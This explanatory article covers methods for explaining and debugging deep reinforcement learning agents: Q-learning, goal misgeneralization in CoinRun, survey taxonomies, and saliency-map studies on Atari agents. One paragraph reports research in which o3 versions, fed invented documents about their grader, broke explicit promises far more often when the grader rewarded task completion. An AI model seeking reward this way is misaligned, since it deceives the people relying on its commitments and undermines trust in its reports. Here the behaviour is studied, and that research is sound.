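# Explaining and debugging deep reinforcement learning agents: surveys, explanation methods and diagnostic tools

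## Why trained agents need explaining, and the concepts involved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes an environment such as a video game, chooses an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) lists successes in Atari games, Go, StarCraft II, robotics, communication networks and finance. But training produces a large set of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them why the agent chose an action. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of methods for making such agents' decisions understandable to people. Researchers have also built debugging tools: small test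 environments, programs that display training runs, and programs that detect faults in them.

### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the possible configurations of the environment), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step $t$, the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

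The agent's objective is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent receives a final reward of 1. That reward is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route is worth more. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. If a trained agent seems hasty, part of the reason may therefore be the discount factor its designer chose.

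The value of a state, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return that an agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows policy $\pi$. The Q-value does the same for a state and an action together:

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

$Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. These numbers are the closest thing to a reason that many agents contain, but they explain little. If an agent's estimate is 4.1 for turning left and 3.9 for turning right, an observer can tell which action it rates higher and by how much, but not what in the scene accounts for the difference.

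### How the agents learn

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q-values, and the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, whose network goes by the name DQN, on seven Atari games. The input was the last four screens, shrunk and in shades of grey, and the output was one number per available action. Training rests on a simple consistency condition: the Q-value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. So after each step from $s$ to $s'$ the algorithm computes a target,

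$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and shifts the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards it. (When the episode ends at $s'$, the target is just $r$.) Because the target contains the network's own estimates, a mistake about one state can spread to the states that lead to it. The algorithm also keeps a replay memory of recent experience, a million frames in this case, and trains on random samples from it, since consecutive frames are too much alike to learn from efficiently. The network beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. One detail matters for anyone who later tries to explain such an agent: during training Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1. An account of its play in terms of big and small prizes would be wrong from the start.

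Actor-critic methods learn the policy directly. The actor is a network that outputs action probabilities, and training changes its weights so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Returns vary widely between episodes, so training on the raw return alone is slow and unstable. The critic, a second network or a second output of the same one, therefore learns to estimate the value of each state, and the actor's update depends on whether an action turned out better or worse than that estimate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits how much a single update can change the policy. Only the actor picks actions, and the critic influences them only through training, so the critic's estimates can differ from what the actor does.

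Both kinds of agent have to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best, because otherwise they would never discover a better one. The simplest method is ε-greedy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the best-looking one otherwise. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Boltzmann exploration instead makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value. For two actions with estimated values of 4.90 and 5.10, *Reinforcement Learning* calculates probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 under one Boltzmann setting, whereas ε-greedy with ε at 0.1 would give 0.05 and 0.95. Exploration determines what the agent experiences, so an odd habit may only mean that the agent hardly ever tried an alternative.

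### Why a policy is harder to explain than an image classifier

Someone explaining an image classifier's label has the picture, the correct answer and a training set that was complete before learning began. Reinforcement learning is usually harder to explain, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), because actions have long-term consequences, actions and states depend on each other, and agents collect their own data.

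In an Atari game, feedback about an action may come thousands of time steps later, as Mnih and colleagues point out, so the reason for a move may lie in a part of the game that is not yet on the screen. Explanation is also difficult because the training data depend on the agent's current estimates. If the network rates "left" highest, most of its new experience comes from the left-hand side of the game, and this changes if it comes to rate "right" highest. A finished policy therefore depends on a long series of earlier policies and what each happened to encounter, and by the end of training a fixed-size replay memory has overwritten most of that record.

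A high return also does not show what the agent learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO until they reached the end of these levels competently, then put the coin in random accessible places. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They could still jump and dodge but pursued the wrong goal, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same return in the training levels, so the training score could not show which goal the agents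 had learned.

The test score needs careful interpretation because an agent that runs through a level will touch some coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed it somewhat less often, so "ignores" is slightly too strong a word. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The gap may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

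Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could cope with coins anywhere. But a developer would only think of changing the coin positions after working out what the agent was doing.

"It runs to the right-hand end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have learned to move right or to move to the wall where the coin used to be. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues used an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, however, gave its highest values to states just in front of the wall, and across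 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so the critic's values would have been an unfaithful explanation of the actor's behaviour. Faithfulness is the usual term for the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the agent.

Image classifiers can be right for the wrong reasons too. One pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. This kind of error can have larger consequences in an agent, because a capable agent can use everything it has learned to pursue the wrong goal.

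Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models, whose learned aims matter for the same reason. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to change what each version believed about its grader, the process that scores its output. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. Most explanation methods and diagnostic tools, however, come from work on agents that play games or control vehicles and robots.

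### Who wants explanations, and for what

When an agent fails, developers want to know why. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a robotaxi driving system that learned to brake needlessly hard near cyclists, which raised the risk of rear-end collisions. They suggest several possible causes for such failures. The agent may have too little information about its surroundings, it may have met situations unlike its training, or the reward may have encouraged the behaviour. The first calls for better inputs, the second for more varied training and the third for a new reward. In CoinRun, the reward was fine and the problem was in the levels, so rewriting the reward would have been wasted effort.

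Users have to decide whether to rely on an agent. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to the treatment of sepsis, for example, and a doctor who receives a recommendation from such a system needs a way to tell when to follow it. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that explainable systems would be more trustworthy, but that trust also depends on factors such as a person's appetite for risk. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could increase the doctor's trust without justifying it, and leave the doctor worse off.

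To settle accountability, regulators need to know whether an autonomous car is safe enough to be on the road and who is responsible after an accident, which makes inspection before deployment especially valuable. Glanois and colleagues observe that a good explanation may look completely different to an end-user, an engineer and a legislator. A heat map over the pixels of one frame might give an engineer a useful hint but would hardly help a regulator who needs to know how a car behaves at every junction. Glanois and colleagues also expect transparent systems to be easier to debug and correct. This is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular explanation helps anybody repair an agent.

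### Two distinctions

An explanation of a trained agent describes what drives one finished policy. A developer may instead need to know how well the learning algorithm works, for instance whether it explores well enough to find a distant reward. Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, built a set of small diagnostic environments for this purpose, in which success or failure points to one ability or defect. They let an algorithm learn in each environment and measure only its observable behaviour, so they can compare algorithms with quite different internals. (They use "agent" for the thing that learns, while XRL papers often use it for the resulting policy.) If an environment is small enough to solve exactly, a developer can also compare the learned Q-values with the true ones.

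Neither kind of work replaces the other. A poor score in a diagnostic environment casts doubt on the algorithm or its settings, but it does not explain why a particular policy turned left. An algorithm can also learn efficiently and still produce a policy with the wrong goal. For example, PPO would have passed a test on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is in its usual place.

The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. A post-hoc explanation is produced for an already trained agent without changing it, often using an additional model. An interpretable policy is one that people can read directly; *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees and programs as examples. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a property of the model and "explainability" for the post-hoc operation, while others use the two words interchangeably.

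Post-hoc methods let the developer keep whatever network performs best, but the explanation may be unfaithful. With an interpretable policy, people can read the model that actually chooses the actions, but the policy is restricted to forms simple enough to follow, which may not suit some tasks. A policy's form also doesn't guarantee much interpretability by itself. Glanois and colleagues call a model simulatable if a person could work through its calculation, and they point out that a very deep decision tree is not simulatable, while a neural network with only a few hidden units may be. The inputs have to make sense as well, because a short rule is still obscure if nobody understands the features it uses.

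Some methods can produce either an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. Suppose a developer trains a network and then fits a small decision tree to imitate it. If the tree replaces the network in controlling the agent, it is an interpretable policy and should be judged by how well it performs. If the network still controls the agent and the tree only describes the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and it is false in every state where the two choose different actions.

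## How surveys classify the explanation methods

The first surveys of explainable reinforcement learning borrowed the division into post-hoc explanations and interpretable policies from research on classifiers. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with a division by scope. A local explanation accounts for one choice of action, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. They found that most methods imitate a complex model with a simpler one instead of building a simple one from the start, and that researchers often neglect the human user and ignore work on explanation in psychology and philosophy. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, whose survey also first appeared in 2020, likewise separated explanations that come from the model's own structure from those produced afterwards.

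The finding about imitation may no longer hold. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 54 works that learn an understandable policy directly and 34 that fit an understandable substitute, called a surrogate model, to an existing policy. The comparison is rough because the survey includes work not intended as explanation. For example, four of the ten papers on directly learned decision trees do not aim at interpretability.

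In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) object that categories borrowed from work on explaining classifiers ignore what is specific to reinforcement learning, such as the reward. Most later surveys therefore use categories based on parts of the reinforcement learning process.

### Six schemes, two methods

Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, selected 49 representative papers from 92 candidates. They considered only published single-agent work with explainability or interpretability as a stated goal. Their first group, feature importance, contains explanations that identify which features of the current state affect the agent's action. The second covers the learning process and the environment, including explanations that point to past experiences or to the reward. The third group contains policy-level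 explanations, which summarise long-term behaviour.

In a 2022 survey of deep reinforcement learning, Vouros distinguishes explanations of outcomes, policies and objectives. Qing and colleagues divide methods into four branches: the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task. Methods in the task branch show how the agent splits a long job into smaller ones. They also review methods that feed human knowledge into training, which they say other surveys often ignore. Glanois and colleagues focus on systems that are interpretable in themselves and group them by whether the interpretable part is the input, the model of the environment or the decision-making.

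Cheng and colleagues divide the field into feature, state, dataset and model levels, and also cover language models trained by reinforcement learning. Saulières's much larger survey draws on 12 earlier surveys and reviews more than 250 papers. It sorts them first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action) and then by how they explain it. A revised version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026.

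Placing the same two methods, saliency maps and extracted decision trees, in each scheme makes the differences easier to see. A saliency map highlights the parts of an input image that most affect the agent's output. An extracted decision tree, such as one produced by the VIPER algorithm, is a readable copy of a trained network's policy. The placements for Vouros follow Rachum and colleagues' mapping between surveys.

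| Survey | Categories | Saliency map | Extracted decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance; learning process and environment; policy level | Feature importance | Feature importance |
| Vouros | Outcome; policy; objectives | Outcome | Policy |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model; reward; state; task | State | Agent model |
| Glanois and colleagues | Inputs; environment models; decision-making | Outside all three, as a post-hoc explanation | Decision-making |
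| Cheng and colleagues | Feature; state; dataset; model | Feature | Model |
| Saulières | Policy; sequence; action | Action | Policy |

The surveys differ partly because they sort methods by different things. Rachum and colleagues distinguish the explanation target, which is what is being explained, from the explanation source, which is the information used to explain it. Saulières's three main categories are targets. Most of Cheng and colleagues' levels are closer to sources, since an explanation may single out some pixels, some moments in an episode or some of the training data. A saliency map can therefore be an "action" explanation in Saulières's survey and a "feature" explanation in Cheng and colleagues' without contradiction.

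Similar terms can mean different things in different surveys. Qing and colleagues use "state" explanation to mean one that shows which features of a state influenced the agent, which includes saliency maps. Cheng and colleagues put saliency maps in a different category, because their "state-level" explanations identify the critical steps in a trajectory.

Surveys also differ on where to place decision trees. Milani and colleagues group them with saliency maps because a person can follow the branches for any state and see which features led to the action. Saulières recognises this use but classifies decision trees under policy, since the main product is a readable policy and the explanation of a single action follows from it. Both placements are reasonable, since the same tree can be used to explain a single action or the whole policy.

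Surveys classify other methods even less consistently. Reward decomposition splits an agent's Q-values into named parts, such as the expected gain in speed and the expected penalty for collisions. Milani and colleagues put it under the learning process and the environment, while Saulières puts it under action. EDGE estimates which time steps decided an episode's final reward. Milani and colleagues group it with reward decomposition, Saulières puts it under sequences, and Cheng and colleagues put it at the state level.

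Qing and colleagues criticise Milani and colleagues for this kind of overlap, because a policy written as a program shows which features matter for an action and also describes long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues' own categories overlap too. They put counterfactual states (slightly altered states in which the agent would act differently) under the agent's model, although these could also count as explanations in terms of the state. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because one method can answer several questions.

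Developers may care more about when an explanation has to be prepared. Milani and colleagues note that explanations based on the learning process or the environment generally need extra information or extra learning during training. In reward decomposition, for instance, the designer has to split the reward before the agent starts to learn. A developer who has only a finished agent can still compute a saliency map or extract a tree, but would have to retrain the agent to get a reward breakdown.

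### The pooled count of 2026

In March 2026 Rachum and colleagues combined the categories of Vouros, Milani and colleagues, and Saulières into one classification with five explanation targets. They counted 192 papers on policies (59% of the 328 entries), 105 on actions (32%), 17 on learning, 11 on trajectories and 3 on objectives. They used the table to argue that recurring behaviour, which is broader than one action and narrower than a whole policy, was missing as a target.

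They do not say how they merged the lists or how they handled papers that appear in more than one survey. The first version of Saulières's survey, which is the one they cite, had 89 works on actions, 11 on sequences and 175 on policies. Their count for trajectories is also 11, and the other two surveys have no matching category, which suggests that those entries all came from Saulières. If they also included all of Saulières's works on actions and policies, that survey supplied 275 of the 328 entries.

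Many papers appear in more than one survey. In their 2022 version, Milani and colleagues describe 21 methods that belong under "policy" in the pooled classification, and Saulières also lists all 21 among the policy-level works. Adding the two lists would give 196, more than the pooled 192. This suggests that Rachum and colleagues removed at least some repeats, though the comparison is only indicative because they used a longer, 2024 version of Milani and colleagues' survey.

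Even so, 328 is probably not the number of distinct papers, because a survey can list the same paper in several places, as Saulières does. In the journal version, a 2023 paper by Sequeira and Gervasio counts twice towards the policy total, once because it summarises an agent with selected sequences and once because it measures the influence of features. It appears again under action. The journal version lists 176 works on policies, 13 on sequences and 90 on actions, or 279 in all, but Saulières counts only 238 papers directly within the field. The total is higher because it includes both repeats and works from outside the field.

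The small numbers for objectives and learning are the least reliable part of the table. Saulières's survey supplied most of the papers but has no category for either, so its papers could be counted in those rows only if Rachum and colleagues reclassified them. They name two example papers for objectives and two for learning, and Saulières files all four under policy. One of the four, a 2021 paper by Bica and colleagues, describes an expert's reward in terms of preferences between outcomes. It is an "objective" paper in the pooled table, a "policy" paper for Saulières and a "learning process and environment" paper for Milani and colleagues. Saulières also lists ten works that explain an action by the reward the agent expects. A reader could easily count those as explanations of objectives, which would more than quadruple the objectives row.

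The policy figure is large partly because Saulières defines the category broadly. Of the 176 policy-level works in the journal version, 88 produce interpretable policies, 29 summarise policies, 10 offer visual analysis and 49 make some part of the environment readable, such as its reward function. At least 18 of those 49 do not have explanation as their main purpose. Milani and colleagues excluded papers that explain only the environment, so the gap between policies and actions would be narrower under their rules.

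Explanations of whole trajectories seem rare, however they are counted. Saulières suspects this is a legacy of research on classifiers, where nearly all methods explain either one decision or the whole model. This is plausible, because a classifier has nothing that corresponds to an episode. Milani and colleagues make a similar observation about feature importance, which treats the state as an input to be classified and the action as its label.

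But the count of 11 understates the work on trajectories. Thirteen of the policy summaries that Saulières lists consist of sequences chosen to show how an agent behaves. Saulières classes them as policy explanations because they use the sequences to explain the policy. Cheng and colleagues also describe two methods, AIRS and StateMask, that look for the critical steps in a trajectory. StateMask trains a second network to decide when the agent can act at random without much effect on the final reward, and treats the other steps as critical. Neither method is among the four works that Saulières lists for finding the important elements of a sequence.

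The counts also don't measure how well the methods explain agents. The methods in a hundred papers on extracting policies could all produce unfaithful copies, and one good method for trajectories might be enough for most purposes. The imbalance is a reason to look for neglected questions, but it cannot show that trajectories are harder to explain or that explaining them would help developers more.

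### Where the surveys leave debugging tools

Neither Milani and colleagues nor the main text of Saulières's survey mentions bsuite, the set of small diagnostic environments by Osband and colleagues, or ShinRL, a library that compares learned values with exact ones. Both tools fall outside the surveys' scope. Milani and colleagues included only work that stated explainability or interpretability as a goal, and these tools test how well a learning algorithm works.

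Saulières describes five visual toolkits for inspecting agents and says four are meant to help experts with debugging. One of these, DRLViz, displays an agent's memory during an episode. The fifth toolkit, PolicyExplainer, has eight tools. Users can look up how often the agent takes each action, inspect the Q-values of a state, and ask "why?", "why not?" or "when?" about an action. The program answers these questions with the features that influenced the choice. It works only if the features describing a state already make sense to people. The toolkits and five other works on displaying internal representations and plotting metrics make up visual analysis, the smallest of Saulières's policy groups.

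Saulières comes closest to the idea behind ShinRL when discussing planning, a related field in which a program works out a series of actions from a known description of the problem. Planning researchers have searched for "bugs", states in which the value of the current plan differs from the value of the best plan. Saulières recommends that researchers in explainable reinforcement learning pay more attention to planning and to model checking, which tests whether a program satisfies stated properties. A developer could use such checks to find out whether a policy ever takes an action that the user considers dangerous.

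Milani and colleagues also propose benchmarks for testing explanation methods, much as diagnostic environments test agents. Some would have a known right answer. For example, the best policy for CartPole, a simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, should be expressible as a decision tree, so researchers could check whether a tree-learning method finds it. Other benchmarks would compare explanations of any type, partly by how well people can predict the agent's behavior after seeing them.

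### Gaps on which the surveys agree

The most common complaint is that researchers seldom test their explanations on people. Only 12 of the 49 papers in Milani and colleagues' survey included a user study, and only 55 of the 238 in the journal version of Saulières's survey did. Both shares are a little under a quarter, although the surveys appeared four years apart. The larger survey includes many of the same papers and many older ones, so the similar shares don't prove that nothing has changed, but there is no sign of improvement. Puiutta and Veith's concern that users are neglected therefore still applies.

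More user studies would not be enough. Milani and colleagues stress that researchers have to find out whether explanations are useful and accurate, as well as whether people believe they are. Their example is systems that learn to explain an agent's actions in ordinary language from explanations written by people. These explanations could be unfaithful and still do well in a questionnaire, because they may reflect how a person would reason about the task rather than how the agent chose its action.

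Surveys also agree that the field lacks common standards. Qing and colleagues find no consensus on how to define or measure explainability, and Saulières reports that only 55 of the 238 papers compare their explanations with those of another method in the field. Without such comparisons, a developer who wants to know which features drove an action has little basis for choosing between a dozen techniques. There has been some progress for this kind of explanation. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark by Xiong and colleagues that measures fidelity (also called faithfulness), stability and computing time.

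Qing and colleagues' tables show that explanation methods can have little evidence behind them. They list 21 methods for building agents with a readable policy or value function. Researchers evaluated all 21 by measuring the reward the agent earned and by describing the result, which Qing and colleagues call informal evidence. According to the tables, researchers tested only one of the 21 for whether people could predict the agent's behavior, one for robustness and one for fidelity. Fidelity matters only for those of the 21 that imitate a trained network.

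Some explanations may also leave a developer unsure how to fix an agent. Milani and colleagues discuss a method that records the training experiences that most influenced a decision, and observe that a developer who has this list still may not know how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour. They make a similar point about reward decomposition, which may help laypeople understand an agent's priorities but requires further steps before a developer can act on it. They suggest, as one possibility, tracing each part of the estimated reward back to the experiences that shaped it.

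Cheng and colleagues discuss influence functions, which trace behaviour to training data by estimating how a model would change if one training example were given more weight or removed. Studies of language models found that these estimates performed poorly, and Cheng and colleagues list approximation errors and uncertain convergence during training as possible reasons. They also point out that a change in a model's weights may not change its behaviour, so the examples that change the weights most may not be the ones a developer should remove.

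## Saliency maps on Atari agents

Researchers compute saliency maps of an agent's output in several ways. Jacobian saliency uses the gradient to measure how fast the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Object saliency paints over a whole object, such as one enemy, in the background colour and records how much the Q-values change. Perturbation saliency degrades a small patch of the image and records the change in output.

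Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found Jacobian maps of game-playing agents poor, so they introduced a perturbation method in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something that no longer looks like the game. They wanted a change with an obvious visual meaning, so they blurred one region of the image.

### Blurring one patch at a time

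The agents were actor-critic networks that received greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels. The networks had a memory, so their output at time $t$ depended on all frames so far, $I_{1:t}$, not only the latest frame, $I_t$.

To measure the importance of the region around pixel $(i,j)$, the method first makes a blurred copy of the latest frame, $A(I_t)$. It then mixes this copy with the original, using a mask $M(i,j)$ whose values are highest at $(i,j)$ and fade towards zero over several pixels:

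$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the result is blurry near $(i,j)$ and sharp everywhere else. If the ball in Pong is at that point, the blur spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

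The next step is to run the network on both versions and compare its logits, the raw scores for the actions before the network converts them to probabilities. If $\pi_u$ stands for the list of logits and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same sequence with only its last frame altered, the saliency of the region for the actor is half the squared change:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

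Suppose there are three actions and the blur changes their logits from (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). The saliency is then $\tfrac12(1.0^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2) = 0.58$. The formula for the critic uses its estimate of the state's value instead:

$$S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl( V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \bigr)^2$$

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen and laid it over the game, with the actor's saliency in blue and the critic's in red.

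### What the maps seemed to reveal

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded from the saliency maps that the agent had overfitted to this one opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the game is deterministic. While the ball was approaching, the agent's own paddle was almost the only thing salient, and after the kill shot only the ball was. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from watching the agent play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

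The ball may also have had so little saliency because the method blurs only the latest frame, and a network with a memory may be able to work out the ball's position from earlier ones. A match against a different opponent would have tested overfitting more directly. Greydanus and colleagues tested memory separately by shrinking the network's memory vector by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this affected the policy most just before the ball touched the paddle, although they point out that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

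In Space Invaders, Greydanus and colleagues had been unsure whether the agent aimed at individual targets or sprayed shots at dense groups. The maps showed one alien becoming salient for the actor before the agent shot at it, and then for the critic as the reward approached. They interpreted this as aiming. In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. The critic's saliency at the tunnel site appeared suddenly and lasted about 70 frames, so the researchers described the agent as entering a "tunneling mode".

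They also looked at agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents showed little saliency on the ghosts or on Pac-Man, but a good deal on the corridors. This led them to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost earned zero instead of a penalty. A developer could act on this finding, but the researchers did not report retraining the agent with a penalty, so the diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

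### The hint pixels

None of these interpretations had a known right answer, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they knew one. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, encoding the action that a strong expert agent rated most likely to be right. They trained one set of agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames, and a control set on frames whose hint pixels had random values. Both sets scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two sets in all three games, because the hint pixels were salient only for the agents trained with informative hints.

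An experiment with 31 students tested whether the maps helped non-experts. The students watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
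| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of students who answered correctly rose from 11 to 18. Before seeing the maps, 67.7% named the ball as the main information used by the overfitted agent, and with the maps the same percentage identified the hint pixels. Everyone saw the maps second, so part of the gain could come from watching the clips again, although in their comments the students generally attributed their change of mind to the highlighted dots.

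The hint-pixel experiment is the paper's best evidence that the maps are faithful and useful. But the hint pixels were an easy case because they sat in a fixed place, apart from the game, and directly encoded the answer. A map that exposes such a cue may still be misleading about whether an agent has learned about tunnels.

### Testing the stories told about the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of reinforcement learning agents. They reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support. Eight of the 46 were interpretations by Greydanus and colleagues, and none of those eight had such support.

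One of the three exceptions came from a 2019 paper by Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. Other claims would be hard to test. One was that a diver in Seaquest was "misunderstood as an enemy", and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would disprove it.

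They suggest a template for claims that can fail:

> {concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}

For the tunnel in Breakout, *X* is the bricks, *R* is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and *B* is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Written this way, the claim implies that a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too, which an experimenter can check.

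Checking an explanation drawn from a saliency map requires changing the game's state, which includes the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks. The game draws the screen from this state, and the network computes its action from the screen. The blurring that produces the map alters the screen after the game has drawn it, without changing the state. The network therefore receives an image that the game could never produce, and its output may not reflect how it behaves in play. If an experimenter moves the bricks in the game's state instead, the game redraws a sharp and consistent screen. Atrey and colleagues did this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly.

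Changing one part of the state can accidentally alter something else that matters. Moving the player's character, for instance, also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues therefore looked for changes that preserve the concept under test, such as mirroring a wall of bricks, which keeps any tunnel through it intact.

They trained new agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and computed Jacobian, object and perturbation maps. In an original Breakout frame, the tunnel was highly salient. When they mirrored the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, the saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel to its new place. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Saliency therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's location, and the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at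 tunnels does not hold for tunnels in general.

This result counts against the explanation more than against the map. The map may have correctly shown that this network responded strongly to that part of the screen. The mistake was to infer that the network had a general concept of a tunnel from its response to one place where tunnels usually appeared.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score to zero at intervals, changing it at random, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The agent earned less reward under these changes, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern.

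For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. These correlations are all weak, and the paper's text describes all but one as statistically insignificant, although its appendix shows that only the lowest is. For perturbation saliency, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02. The map correctly highlighted the score as important to this agent, since altering it harmed the agent's performance. But someone with only the map could not have told a harmless change to the score from a damaging one, or worked out what the agent used the score for.

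The last hypothesis was that enemies close to the player are more salient because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency had little relation to distance. Perturbation saliency was weakly correlated with distance (−0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies), so an observer had some reason to think that nearby enemies stood out. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation mostly disappeared (−0.13 to 0.13). Distance therefore had little effect on saliency, and the pattern in ordinary play probably came from something else that varied with distance.

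Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without further tests. Their experiments support this, but they covered only two games and one kind of agent, and the researchers proposed the two Amidar hypotheses themselves.

### Comparing maps with the network itself

A story about a map can be wrong even if the map is accurate, so it also helps to test the maps separately. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. Besides the blurring method, they included:

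- Occlusion Sensitivity, which slides a plain patch over the screen.
- RISE, which hides many random combinations of regions and averages the results.
- LIME, which divides the screen into segments and fits a simple model to the effect of hiding them.
- SARFA, which looks for regions that affect the chosen action in particular and gives less weight to those that mainly affect the alternatives.

As a sanity check, they first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A faithful map should change a great deal, because it now describes a different network. Most methods passed, but the blurring method's maps changed little when they randomized the output layer, even though this layer affects the agent's decision most directly.

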